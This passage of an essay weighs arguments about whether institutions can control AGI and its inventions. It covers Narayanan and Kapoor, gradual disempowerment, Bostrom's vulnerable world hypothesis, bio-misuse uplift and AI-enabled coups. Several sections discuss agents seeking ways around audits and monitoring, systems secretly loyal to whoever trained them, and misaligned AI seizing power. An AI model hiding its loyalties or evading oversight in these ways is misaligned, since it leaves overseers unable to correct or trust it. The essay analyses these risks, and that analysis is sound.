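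This is good evidence that people have been slow to rely on AI, but weaker evidence that their slowness protects them, because institutions also delay things for bad reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor's own example is air traffic control, which still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century despite the enormous cost of not replacing it. Such delays hold up safe inventions along with dangerous ones, so slowness counts as control only if somebody uses the time to find out which inventions are dangerous.

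### Intelligence and power

Pessimists such as Yudkowsky and Soares infer a system's ability to take over from its intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "intelligence" mixes up capability, which is what a system can do on a task, with power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. They propose treating the two separately (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). An AGI might be able to design a microbe but lack the laboratory, money or licence to release it, and people decide whether to provide them.

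They add that people owe their power to learning and tools, not to better brains. Narayanan says an ancient person would find a modern one superintelligent, although the two have the same biology. AI is another tool, so progress in AI also makes people more capable, and the contest that matters is between AI acting alone and people who use AI. Narayanan also thinks many tasks have limits that no intelligence could overcome. For example, chaos in the atmosphere means that nobody will ever predict the exact weather a year ahead.

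The guide applies this to political forecasting, predicting that AI will not do meaningfully better than teams of trained people with simple software, because extra computation helps much less with elections than with chess. The blogger Scott Alexander objects that people evolved on the African savanna, where nothing selected for the best possible forecasts, so there is no reason to think people are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that his objection again treats human ability as a matter of biology.

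Even if they are right about forecasting, a system could gain power by being faster or more numerous than people, without being better at forecasting elections. Its inventions could also bring it power that nobody chose to give it, as Bostrom feared. The distinction is most useful against the idea that a high score on a reasoning test brings power by itself. It does not show that people can keep an AGI's power small once they have asked it to do lucrative research.

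Narayanan and Kapoor are nonetheless confident about control. The guide says that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthroughs. They would rely on familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and fail-safes. But these methods have mostly been used on machines that did not look for ways around them, and an agent might. The methods also work only if firms keep using them. Narayanan says a world in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be catastrophic for dignity and democracy, even if the systems were aligned. He wants policy to prevent this but expects the politics to be hard.

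### Preparing for harm

Thompson accepts the argument about slow economic change but not the argument about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor answer him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They concede that an attacker can do damage without waiting for firms and public bodies to adopt a technology, so slow diffusion cannot be their defence against misuse. They rely instead on the balance between attackers and defenders and on resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it.

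The alternative is nonproliferation, which tries to keep a dangerous capability out of most people's hands. It partly worked for nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. Narayanan and Kapoor see no equivalent for AI. The basic techniques are public, and they estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. Restrictions on release would buy a few months, after which governments would have to restrict more and more to get the same effect. They remind readers that the US government once tried to limit encryption software, which later made online banking and shopping possible. (Aguirre, by contrast, thinks governments could control AI through the handful of companies that make its chips.)

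Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of resilience comes from computer security. For years, automated tools have found software flaws at a scale no person could match. Attackers and defenders could both get the tools freely, but defenders had better access to their own systems, and the tools came to be used mainly for defense. Against engineered diseases, Narayanan and Kapoor propose that companies screen orders for synthetic DNA and that authorities track dangerous materials. Both measures would work whether or not an attacker had help from AI.

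Narayanan and Kapoor's account of government weakens the case, however. Resilience requires legislatures to find money, agencies to cooperate, and schools, hospitals and power companies to repair their defences. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the US federal government is bad at these tasks and that its efforts so far have been underwhelming. They conclude that it should improve. Improvement would be sensible under any theory of AI, but a plan that depends on it is not obviously more practical than one that depends on export controls.

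Resilience also requires that something is left to recover. It suits a computer worm that does billions of dollars in damage before a software update stops it. It suits the self-spreading microbe much less, because the microbe is easiest to stop before its first release. Narayanan and Kapoor don't reject precaution in such cases, but they ask for stronger justification when a government restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people who would not cause the harm themselves, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking.

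### An AI-designed drug in human trials

The drug rentosertib shows how institutions handle an invention when AI has done much of the discovery. It is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease of unknown cause that scars the lungs and kills many patients. Insilico Medicine's AI software predicted that blocking a protein called TNIK would slow the scarring, and generated molecules to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took about 18 months to get from finding the target to choosing a molecule for formal testing. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* warns that such figures come from the industry.

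The drug then went through the same stages as any other. A phase 1 trial in 78 healthy volunteers tested whether people tolerated it and how the body processed it. A phase 2a trial followed, which Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) report in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, it enrolled 71 adults with the disease in China and randomly assigned them to four nearly equal groups. For 12 weeks, three groups took the drug, at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day, and the fourth took a placebo. Patients could continue their usual medicines, and neither they nor their doctors knew which group they were in.

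The main measure of benefit was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. Drug Discovery and Development reports that it rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the group that took 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group, a difference of about 119 mL. Serious side effects from treatment were uncommon and occurred at similar rates in all groups. Liver damage and diarrhoea were the side effects that most often led patients to stop treatment.

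People could learn something from this trial without understanding how the software chose TNIK. Patients were assigned the drug at random, so a large enough difference between the groups would be evidence that the drug worked, whoever or whatever had designed it. This is a real answer to the worry that people cannot control inventions they could not have made.

The trial was small, though, with about 18 people in each group. If the drug caused a dangerous reaction in one patient in 100, the chance that none of the roughly 53 people who took it would have that reaction is 0.99^53, or about 59%. Researchers would need about 300 treated patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. The trial's small size also makes the benefit uncertain, and *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* treats it as something that further trials must confirm. Researchers have planned a US trial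 with 60 patients. *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment*, in Drug Discovery News, reports that Insilico plans a phase 3 trial, the large kind that regulators normally want before they approve a drug.

These stages also limit how much AI can speed up medicine. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* reports that the company now takes an average of 13 months to go from starting a project to naming a candidate drug, compared with 2.5 to 4 years in the industry. It also reports that no drug discovered with AI had yet passed all its clinical trials. Narayanan says trials take 10 to 15 years. If discovery takes 4 years and trials take 10, cutting discovery to 13 months shortens the total from 14 years to about 11, and even instant discovery would only shorten it to 10.

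This staged control is possible for rentosertib because a patient who has a bad reaction can stop taking the pills, and researchers can try the drug on a few people before deciding whether to run a large trial. Neither is true of the microbe, whose first trial in an open field might also be its general release. Drug approval is also precautionary, because the law bars Insilico from selling the drug without approval, even if no one has shown that it does harm. Precaution is one of the three features that make Narayanan and Kapoor wary of government action. Drug approval lacks the other two, because it restricts the company whose own product might do the harm, and because legislatures created it long ago by ordinary lawmaking. Most other things an AGI might invent have no equivalent system, so someone would have to create one.

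### A century of inventions in ten years

Trials worked for rentosertib when few such drugs were arriving, but the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse think they could arrive much faster. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI able to do research could soon supply much more research effort than all human scientists. They estimate that the world might then see a century's worth of technological progress in a decade.

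At that pace, a ten-year approval process would span what used to be a hundred years of invention, as if a regulator had started to examine a medicine in 1925, before the discovery of penicillin, and announced its decision in 2025. The medicine would probably be obsolete by then, and the regulator's criteria for testing it might be too. A law that took two years to pass would fall behind by what used to be 20 years of invention.

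The number of inventions under review would grow as well. When inventions arrive at a steady rate, the number under review equals the number that arrive each year multiplied by the years each review takes. If 50 drugs a year enter trials that last ten years, 500 are in trials at any time. If 500 a year enter, 5,000 are in trials. If each drug needs 3,000 volunteers in total, the trials would have to recruit 1.5 million new people a year instead of 150,000. A regulator could hire more staff and use AI to read applications, but it could not produce more patients with a rare lung disease. It would have to leave most drugs in a queue, approve them on less evidence, or choose which ones deserved a trial.

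However, medicine would not advance by a century in a decade if every drug still needed ten years of trials. It would have a century's worth of designs, most of them untested. The estimate can come true in full only where technologies avoid such delays or institutions abandon them. Progress might therefore be fastest in fields with the weakest approval requirements, such as software, and in weapons that governments develop for themselves.

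Experiments and manufacturing would slow progress even without a regulator. Let s be the share of research time that AI can't shorten, such as waiting for cells to grow or for a factory to make parts, and let AI do everything else k times faster. The overall speed-up is 1/(s + (1 − s)/k). If half of the time is waiting and AI does the rest 100 times faster, research goes only about twice as fast. A century of progress in a decade is a tenfold speed-up, which would require waiting to make up less than a tenth of research time.

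People who expect a fast acceleration would say that s is not fixed. AI systems could run thousands of experiments side by side, choose more informative ones, or replace some with simulations. AI-designed robots could build laboratories faster. These are reasonable points for chemistry and engineering, but such methods help least with effects that are slow by nature, such as the microbe's effect on a forest.

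### The evidence on acceleration so far

The fastest scenarios depend on AI that improves AI. Each improvement makes the system a better researcher, but it also leaves fewer easy improvements to find. Progress speeds up or slows down depending on which effect is stronger. Suppose AI research takes 12 months to double the ability of its systems. If each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold gain, take less than four years. If each takes a quarter longer instead, the same ten doublings take about 33 years. A modest difference in how hard ideas are to find therefore determines whether institutions have a few years to adapt or a few decades.

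Some evidence comes from Anthropic, which in September 2026 published an index of how far AI had automated the company's AI research and development. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to make the ratings. It had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

These findings are consistent. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, the whole would go only about 1.35 times faster (1/0.74). To double the pace, AI would have to take over at least half of the work. (This treats a share of the work as a share of the time, which is only roughly right.) So the lack of a doubling in 2026 is weak evidence about what would happen at 60% or 90%, and AI's share rose very quickly in six months.

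Narayanan has two answers. First, "recursive self-improvement" might mean only that an AI system tries many small changes to its own design and keeps the ones that work, which researchers have automated for years. He considers this very different from replacing the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people who improve AI worldwide. Second, he argues that even real self-improvement in a laboratory would not change clinical trials, old computer systems or the law.

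But his confidence has limits. The guide says that the framework should hold even if AI improves itself, but concedes in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if self-improvement is achieved. In the 2026 talk, Narayanan defends the framework "unless and until" some such break with the past occurs, so it applies only before the event that most worries his opponents.

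### Inventions that need no slow adoption

A technology usually does good only after many people have learned to use it well, but it may do harm as soon as one person uses it badly. Electricity took 40 years to transform factories, whose owners had to change their habits, while a computer worm can do damage without any such change. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that 15-year-olds once took major e-commerce websites offline.

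One of the old delays no longer applies to software. The guide acknowledges that companies can now give hundreds of millions of people a new AI capability almost instantly, whereas families bought their first computers over many years. It correctly distinguishes this kind of deployment from diffusion, but deployment is all an attacker needs.

Farmers would adopt the nitrogen-fixing microbe in the usual way at first, and a cautious ministry could license it field by field. But suppose 10,000 people have samples, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of releasing it without permission in a given year. The chance that at least one does so that year is about 63%. The microbe would then spread by itself, unaffected by the habits, contracts and insurance rules that usually slow an invention.

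Inventions of this kind should be controlled before anyone can get a sample. Screening DNA orders does this, and Narayanan and Kapoor support it. It is much closer to nonproliferation than their general argument suggests, since it keeps something dangerous out of most people's hands by monitoring a few suppliers. They could make an exception for such inventions without much trouble, but they would have to say in advance which ones qualify, and an AGI might produce one that nobody had thought to list.

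### When switching off costs too much

Slow adoption is also dangerous because people can come to depend on a technology too much to turn it off. Factory owners took 40 years to reorganise their factories around electricity. That gave people plenty of time to write safety rules, but it also left the factories unable to run without electricity. A government today has the legal power to turn off the electricity supply, but it could not survive doing so for long.

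Jan Kulveit and colleagues make a broader argument of this kind in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They suggest that economies and states have served people's interests partly because these institutions needed people. Firms needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems do the work better and more cheaply, institutions need people less and are under less pressure to treat them well. This can happen without any AI rebelling, because each firm or ministry has good reasons to replace some of its staff, and those that hold back fall behind those that don't. People who have lost economic power then find it harder to obtain laws that would restore it.

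This argument applies directly to the institutions that Narayanan and Kapoor trust. Regulators and courts would face the same pressure to use AI as the firms they supervise. A drug agency with 5,000 applications might let AI systems assess them and keep a few people to sign the results. The agency would keep its legal powers, but it might no longer have anyone who could find independent grounds to reject the AI's assessment.

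How bad this would be depends on whether people could reverse it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write that delegation alone does not permanently disempower people, because they may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They describe the problem as a gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), between what AI systems can do at time t and people's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them. They caution that there is no agreed way to measure either quantity, and that a widening gap doesn't prove that control has already failed.

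A hospital might use AI to read scans. In the first year, a regulator could suspend the system, and patients would wait a day longer while radiologists did the work. If hospitals then stopped training radiologists, a suspension ten years later would leave nobody to read the scans, and patients would die while a new generation trained. By that point, suspension would do so much harm that, in Chin and colleagues' terms, the regulator would still have the response but would never choose it.

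Narayanan points out that Geoffrey Hinton predicted about a decade ago that AI would make radiologists all but extinct within five years, and that their number has since grown. He compares knowledge workers to crane operators, who let the machine do the lifting but stay in control of it. He also warns against a "dependence spiral", in which people give AI the tasks they have not mastered and lose what little skill they had. This is close to Kulveit and colleagues' worry, but on the scale of one person. A professor can decide to do his own work first, whereas a firm whose competitors have cut their costs may not have that choice.

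### Signs that the brake is failing

Continued slow adoption of AI would not settle whether institutions can control inventions, since critics expect the trouble to come from a sudden change or a few dangerous inventions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong rather than slightly wrong. They plan to turn their leaderboard for AI agents into an early warning system that would report when agents reach the level of ability needed for large effects in a given field, because their theory would then be about to face a serious test.

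The delay itself would be more direct evidence. If hospitals, banks or armies let AI make high-stakes decisions within a year or two of its becoming able to, without a person who could really overrule it, adaptation would no longer be taking decades. Drug agencies that began to accept AI simulations in place of large trials would still be in control if they had first checked that the simulations predicted the results of hundreds of past trials, but not if they had accepted them because the queue had grown too long or because a neighbouring country had done so.

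The main evidence on speed would be a sustained doubling in the pace of AI research, especially if other sciences then sped up too. Producing designs faster would count for less than producing working products faster. For inventions that can take effect without being adopted, the evidence might be a single case in which a small group used an AI-designed organism or program to do serious damage before any institution had a decision to make.

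Dependence is easier to test in advance, because people can try switching systems off. A hospital group, a power company or a ministry could suspend its AI systems for a week and see whether its staff could still do the essential work. Aviation authorities could make similar tests a condition of a licence. If an organisation refused because a week without AI would be too dangerous, that would show it already depended on AI.

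## The case that an obedient AGI could still lead its owners to destroy themselves

Suppose people solve the control problem. The AGI follows its owners' instructions, hides nothing from them, and stops when they tell it to. The owners might still be in danger from whatever it invents for them.

Bostrom gives the best-known argument for this view in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back, since a technology can't be un-invented. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls are mixed blessings or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn mostly white balls, some grey ones and so far no black one, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

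Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb. A bomb requires several kilograms of material that is very difficult to make, but nobody knew this in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom imagines that anyone could have built a bomb from common household materials. In that case, Szilard could not have explained the danger to his colleagues without spreading the secret. A ban on nuclear physics would have made students wonder what the government was hiding, and scientists abroad would still have made the same discovery.

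The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve problems that require states to cooperate, especially when their security is at stake.
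- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or as world economic output falling by more than half for over a decade. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza together killed less than half that share of the population. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

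An obedient AGI would draw balls faster. It would not by itself change any of the three features, since they describe people and governments.

### Four kinds of black ball

Bostrom sorts the dangers into four types. In a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that somebody in the apocalyptic residual will use it. The easier it is to use, the less destructive it has to be. If five moderately skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort could kill billions, a single success would be enough to devastate civilization.

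Reducing the number of people with such motives would help surprisingly little. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, and the number needed to devastate civilisation is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 and 10,000 on a logarithmic scale. Halving the group to 5,000 would prevent disaster only if the number needed lies between 5,000 and 10,000. That range covers about 7.5% of the scale (0.30 of its four powers of ten), so the risk would fall by about 7.5%. Bostrom estimates a reduction of 5% or 10%.

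A Type-2a vulnerability gives powerful states a reason to do enormous damage. During the Cold War, neither superpower expected to destroy all of the other's missile submarines in a surprise attack, so each had to expect retaliation. If a new technology had made those submarines easy to find, each government would have had a reason to strike first, if only for fear that the other would. An obedient AGI could supply such a technology in response to an innocent request. A navy that asked for a better way to guard its coast might receive a method of tracking every submarine in the ocean. Amodei also worries that powerful AI could find ways to strike submarines or disable the satellites that detect a launch, though he acknowledges that neither may be feasible.

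In a Type-2b vulnerability, very many people each do slight damage. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that ordinary use of fossil fuels would warm the world by 15 or 20 degrees instead of 3. The nitrogen-fixing microbe could cause a smaller problem of this kind if every farmer who used it saved money on fertiliser and added a little nitrogen to a river. Bostrom thinks a private gain of less than 1% of income might tempt half the world's people into doing damage of this kind.

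### Accidents that nobody chose

The fourth type, Type-0, is an invention with a hidden effect that devastates civilisation by accident. It requires no terrorist, hostile state or careless consumer. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that starts turning ordinary matter into "strange matter", destroying the planet. According to analysis of real experiments, the chance of this is practically zero, but the analysis could be wrong. A report might give a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster. If one such report in 1,000 contains a serious mistake, and the chance of disaster in those cases is one in 1,000, the real risk is about one in a million, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

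Scientists have made mistakes of this kind. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, the designers of a new American hydrogen bomb calculated that it would explode with a force of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. It produced 15. They had assumed that only one of the two main forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute to the reaction, but the other contributed more. Radioactive fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom considers it lucky that this calculation was wrong rather than the earlier one, which found that an atomic explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

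He defines Type-0 narrowly. If rivals go ahead despite a known 1% risk because each fears that the other will get there first, he counts the case as Type-2a, since the problem is competition. In a Type-0 case, they would go ahead even if they trusted each other completely, because they would all have underestimated the danger. A treaty to end their rivalry would therefore not save them, but more caution might, provided that nobody less cautious followed.

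An AGI could make such accidents more or less likely. It might well have noticed the lithium mistake. But Bostrom expects the risk to be greatest when a technology creates conditions that have never existed, and the AGI would have little evidence about those conditions.

Research on "mirror life", which Amodei describes, shows how an attractive project could lead to such a danger. Many of the molecules in living things come in a left-handed or right-handed form, like gloves. Reversed versions might make longer-lasting medicines. In 2024, a group of prominent scientists warned that a complete organism built from reversed molecules could be extremely dangerous, because nothing alive might be able to digest it and it might crowd out other life. Amodei acknowledges that it is very uncertain whether anyone could make such organisms and what they would do. The scientists wrote that mirror bacteria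 might be possible within one to a few decades, but Amodei thinks a powerful enough AI could get there much sooner. A company that wanted only better medicines might have started its AGI on this research before anyone had thought of the danger.

### What small risks add up to

Bostrom gives no figure for the chance that a particular invention is a black ball, but a hypothetical one shows how small risks accumulate. If each invention independently has a probability p of being catastrophic, the probability that at least one of n inventions is catastrophic is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 in 10,000, the risk is about 9.5% for a thousand inventions and about 63% for ten thousand. An AGI that produced a century's worth of inventions in a decade would reach ten thousand in a tenth of the time.

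This calculation assumes that every invention is equally dangerous, that the risks are independent, and that nobody improves the world's defences between inventions. The answer changes a lot when these assumptions are false.

The risks of different inventions may not be independent. There might be a 90% chance that the urn contains no black balls, and a 10% chance that one ball in 1,000 is black. The average risk per invention is still 1 in 10,000, but the total risk after ten thousand inventions is about 10% instead of 63%, because there is a 90% chance that there is no black ball to draw. In that case, a long run of safe inventions is some evidence that the urn contains no black balls, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, since nobody would be alive to study the record if the worst kind of black ball had been drawn.

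Defences matter even more, because whether the risk rises or falls with each invention can affect the total more than its starting value does. Suppose each invention makes the world slightly safer, so that the risk from the next one is 0.1% smaller than the last (0.0001, then 0.0000999, and so on). The total risk never rises above about 9.5%, however many inventions follow. If the risk instead grows by 0.1% each time, the total reaches about 85% after three thousand inventions.

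The calculation also treats humanity as a single decision-maker. Suppose 20 companies each own an obedient AGI and want to avoid a disaster, but each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous invention to be safe. If they judge independently, there is an 88% chance that at least one releases it. Bostrom calls this the unilateralist's curse. The most optimistic company decides for everyone, and its AGI may have only followed instructions.

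### When knowledge is enough

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, gave a similar warning in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). The most destructive weapons of the twentieth century required rare materials, secret information or large facilities. Joy feared that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology would require only knowledge, and called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He added that these technologies could copy themselves, so one machine or organism could become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Because companies would develop them for profit, few people would have a reason to publicise the risks.

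Some of his forecasts failed. He thought the breakthrough to "assemblers", machines that build things molecule by molecule, was quite likely within 20 years, but they had not been built by 2020. Knowledge alone has also seldom been enough, because people following written instructions for difficult laboratory work usually need skill and experience too. An AGI could supply some of that skill.

Amodei takes up Joy's argument at this point. He asks readers to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state when his "country of geniuses" appears somewhere in the world in about 2027. It has 50 million inhabitants and can take ten steps of thought for every one taken elsewhere. Amodei would worry about five things. The country might have hostile aims of its own. Terrorists might use some of its people for destruction. A dictator or a company might use them to seize power. Even peaceful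 trade with the country might cause mass unemployment and concentrate wealth. And the flood of new technology might destabilise the world in ways nobody can foresee.

Only the worry about hostile aims disappears if the geniuses do as they are told. Amodei compares an obedient country to one of mercenaries.

He argues that people have been safe from destructive misuse of technology partly because the same person rarely has both the ability and the motive. Someone able to release a plague has usually trained for many years and has a career and a great deal to lose, while someone who wants to kill huge numbers of people usually lacks the discipline to learn how. An AI acting as a patient expert adviser could give the would-be killer that ability.

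Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would mean at least 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. If roughly one person in 100,000 has the skill to cause mass death, and skill is unrelated to motive, the expected number of people with both is 0.08, so there is probably nobody. If AI gave everyone the skill, the number would be 8,000.

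The objection that Amodei takes most seriously is that most of those 8,000 would never act. Violent people are often impatient, a disease might infect its maker, and releasing one would not satisfy many attackers' military fantasies. He agrees that attacks would probably not follow at once. But if only one in 1,000 of these people persisted, there would still be eight attackers. The evidence that AI already helps is limited. Amodei reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested models might double or triple the chance of success in several relevant areas, but this is the company's judgement from tests, not a record of attacks.

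An AGI could refuse such requests if its makers told it to. Anthropic also runs separate programs that detect and block answers about biological weapons, which account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models. Amodei fears that competitors could save money by not using them. He also can't rely on the companies that sell synthetic DNA to catch what the AI companies miss. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order that screening should have stopped.

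### An army that always obeys

Letting very few people use an AGI is one way to keep it from terrorists, but it increases the risk of a coup. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power. According to Forethought's summary, the heads of leading AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the likeliest to try, and they could succeed even in established democracies.

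Even dictators depend on other people today, according to another summary of *AI-enabled coups*. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can delay an order or leak it. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could remove this check. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to themselves. Someone could train a system to appear loyal to the public while secretly serving whoever trained it. Or senior people in a government or an AI project could keep the best systems for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons research to themselves, and build up their power until they were ready to act.

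Perfect obedience makes all of this easier. A general with an obedient AI army would not have to wonder whether it will carry out an unlawful order, as he would with human troops. Amodei has the same fear about automated weapons, that too few people would control them. He is most worried about the Chinese Communist Party, then about democracies that lead in AI, then about undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then about AI companies, one of which he heads.

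The group that seized power might not destroy itself, but it could do terrible harm to everyone else. Bostrom considers rulers who might kill much of their own population if an AI police force could put down any revolt and robots could replace the workers. He adds that they would have less reason to, because they would already be secure and rich. The group might also have trusted its AI too much. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's posting of *AI-enabled coups* thought people who attempted a coup with AI would probably make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power themselves.

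Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects write and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several independent bodies. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier. These measures seem sensible, but sharing has its own risk. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, argues that as such abilities spread, fewer people need to cooperate to cause serious political disruption. It is probably safest to give access to many institutions that can check one another, as long as they remain independent, but not to every individual, because giving everyone an AGI makes terrorism easier and limiting it to a few people makes tyranny easier.

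### The silence of the sky

If advanced technology usually destroys its inventors, that might explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. Joy quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined that some civilisations learn to limit what they do with science and survive, while others perish. Amodei imagines thousands of worlds facing the same test.

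In a 2024 paper, the astronomer Michael Garrett suggested that artificial superintelligence may be a "great filter", a stage that few civilisations survive, and that it may arrive before they settle other planets. He proposed that a technical civilisation typically lasts less than 200 years.

The number of civilisations existing at any time equals the rate at which they appear multiplied by how long they last. If one appears in the galaxy every 100 years and each lasts 200 years, there are about two at any time, and they could easily fail to detect each other. If each lasts a million years, there are 10,000.

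However, this explanation works only if almost every civilisation fails to survive its AI, even though species might differ greatly in how they govern themselves. If civilisations appear at the same rate, but one in 1,000 survives and then lasts a billion years, a survivor emerges every 100,000 years and the galaxy again contains 10,000 of them.

An obedient AGI fits Garrett's explanation for why we have detected no alien civilisations better than a hostile one does. A superintelligence that killed its makers to gain resources might spread across the galaxy in their place, and we should then see signs of it. If an obedient AGI's owners destroyed themselves with something it had invented, it might have no aim of its own to pursue and would stop running when the power stations failed.

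But nothing about the silence points to AI in particular. Life may very rarely begin, intelligence may very rarely evolve, or astronomers may have searched too little of the sky. The silence is a reason to take the possibility of a filter seriously, but it is almost no evidence of whether the filter lies ahead of humanity or behind it. The case for worrying about an obedient AGI is about as strong without the silence as evidence.

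### Whether defence can keep up

The urn calculation showed that total risk can stay low if defences improve with each invention. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a programme for improving defences in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, which he called defensive acceleration. He argued that people should speed up protective technologies, such as those that clean indoor air, detect disease early and make software more secure, instead of slowing all technology down. An obedient AGI could do this defensive research better than any researcher so far.

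How well this would work depends on the offence-defence balance, which is whether a technology makes it easier to do harm or to prevent it. The balance can change as both sides improve. Suppose a program has 1,000 security flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find any given flaw with probability q. Defenders repair the flaws they find, which leaves 1,000 × q × (1 − q) flaws that attackers can use. That is 90 flaws when q is 0.1, 250 when it is 0.5, and about 10 when it is 0.99. Better tools on both sides help attackers at first, then defenders, who can eventually repair nearly everything. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe described this pattern in a 2019 paper on how the balance scales with investment.

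Amodei expects defence to do better in computer security than in biology, at least until new technology changes the balance. He points out that a disease spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it, make a vaccine or treatment, and organise its delivery to huge numbers of people.

Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the living world, which would hunt down dangerous self-copying machines. Joy objected more harshly that such a shield might attack the living world itself, and that developing powerful shields would in general be at least as dangerous as what they were meant to stop. This goes too far, because the defences Buterin has in mind are things like air filters and disease monitoring, which are not weapons. The objection is stronger against active defences, such as an organism released to eat the microbe.

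Bostrom supports faster work on protective technology, but he does not expect it to be enough. With some weapons, attackers may keep the advantage even after people have invented every physically possible defence. An easy attack might also become possible before the defence against it is ready, and an AGI that sped up work on both might not speed them up equally. For example, even after an AGI designs a new air filter, builders still have to install it before it protects anyone.

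### Who reaches into the urn

People decide what to research, and they often have some idea what they will find. The warning about mirror life, for example, came before anyone had made a mirror organism. The urn metaphor is misleading because it suggests that people draw inventions blindly and have no say in what comes out.

Bostrom concedes this. He suggests that the balls might have different textures that hint at their colour, and that elastic bands might connect some of them, so that pulling one out drags others along. He also replaces the single careful hand with a crowd of prospectors who all reach in at once. His principle of differential technological development says that people should slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. The order matters even if every possible invention will come eventually, because people would want to have a vaccine before the disease it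 prevents appears.

He has a good answer to the scientist who says that somebody else will make the discovery anyway. If her work doesn't make the discovery come sooner, she is wasting her time and should stop. If it does, delaying the discovery by even a month could give others useful time to prepare.

Joy wanted people to go further and give up research that was too dangerous, including the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. Bostrom thinks that ending technological progress altogether would itself be a catastrophe, but he accepts limited bans and gives biological weapons as one example of work that nobody should do.

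An obedient AGI would make such choices easier in one respect, because its owners could tell it to stay away from a whole field and it would comply, whereas thousands of curious scientists might not. But its owners, and the owners of every other AGI, would have to want to give that instruction. The UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* criticizes Amodei for overlooking this kind of choice. It argues that he treats the commercial race as inevitable, when leaders like him choose to take part in it.

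### The price of watching everyone

Bostrom argues that if a Type-1 technology became available and its ingredients were everywhere, only extremely effective policing could save civilisation. His deliberately sinister example is the "freedom tag", which everyone would have to wear around the neck. Its cameras and microphones would send everything to AI systems, which would alert a human officer to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that tags for the whole world would cost less than 1% of its economic output, assuming about $140 per person per year. He thinks Type-2a dangers would require a global authority strong enough to restrain states.

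He also argues that people could not safely wait to build such a system until they needed it. Building it would take years, and a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning. Governments could build it in advance and leave it mostly unused, but he admits that this would create the means for "turnkey totalitarianism".

Readers disagree about whether Bostrom is recommending this. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* criticizes him, and in a discussion of the essay, its writer maintains that Bostrom explicitly advocates worldwide surveillance if the urn contains certain black balls. Bostrom does write that the world would need it in that case, but he says he offers no judgement on whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and he lists many drawbacks. Surveillance could protect tyrants from rebellion and make people afraid to say anything unusual. A world government that fell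 into bad hands might never let anyone try something better.

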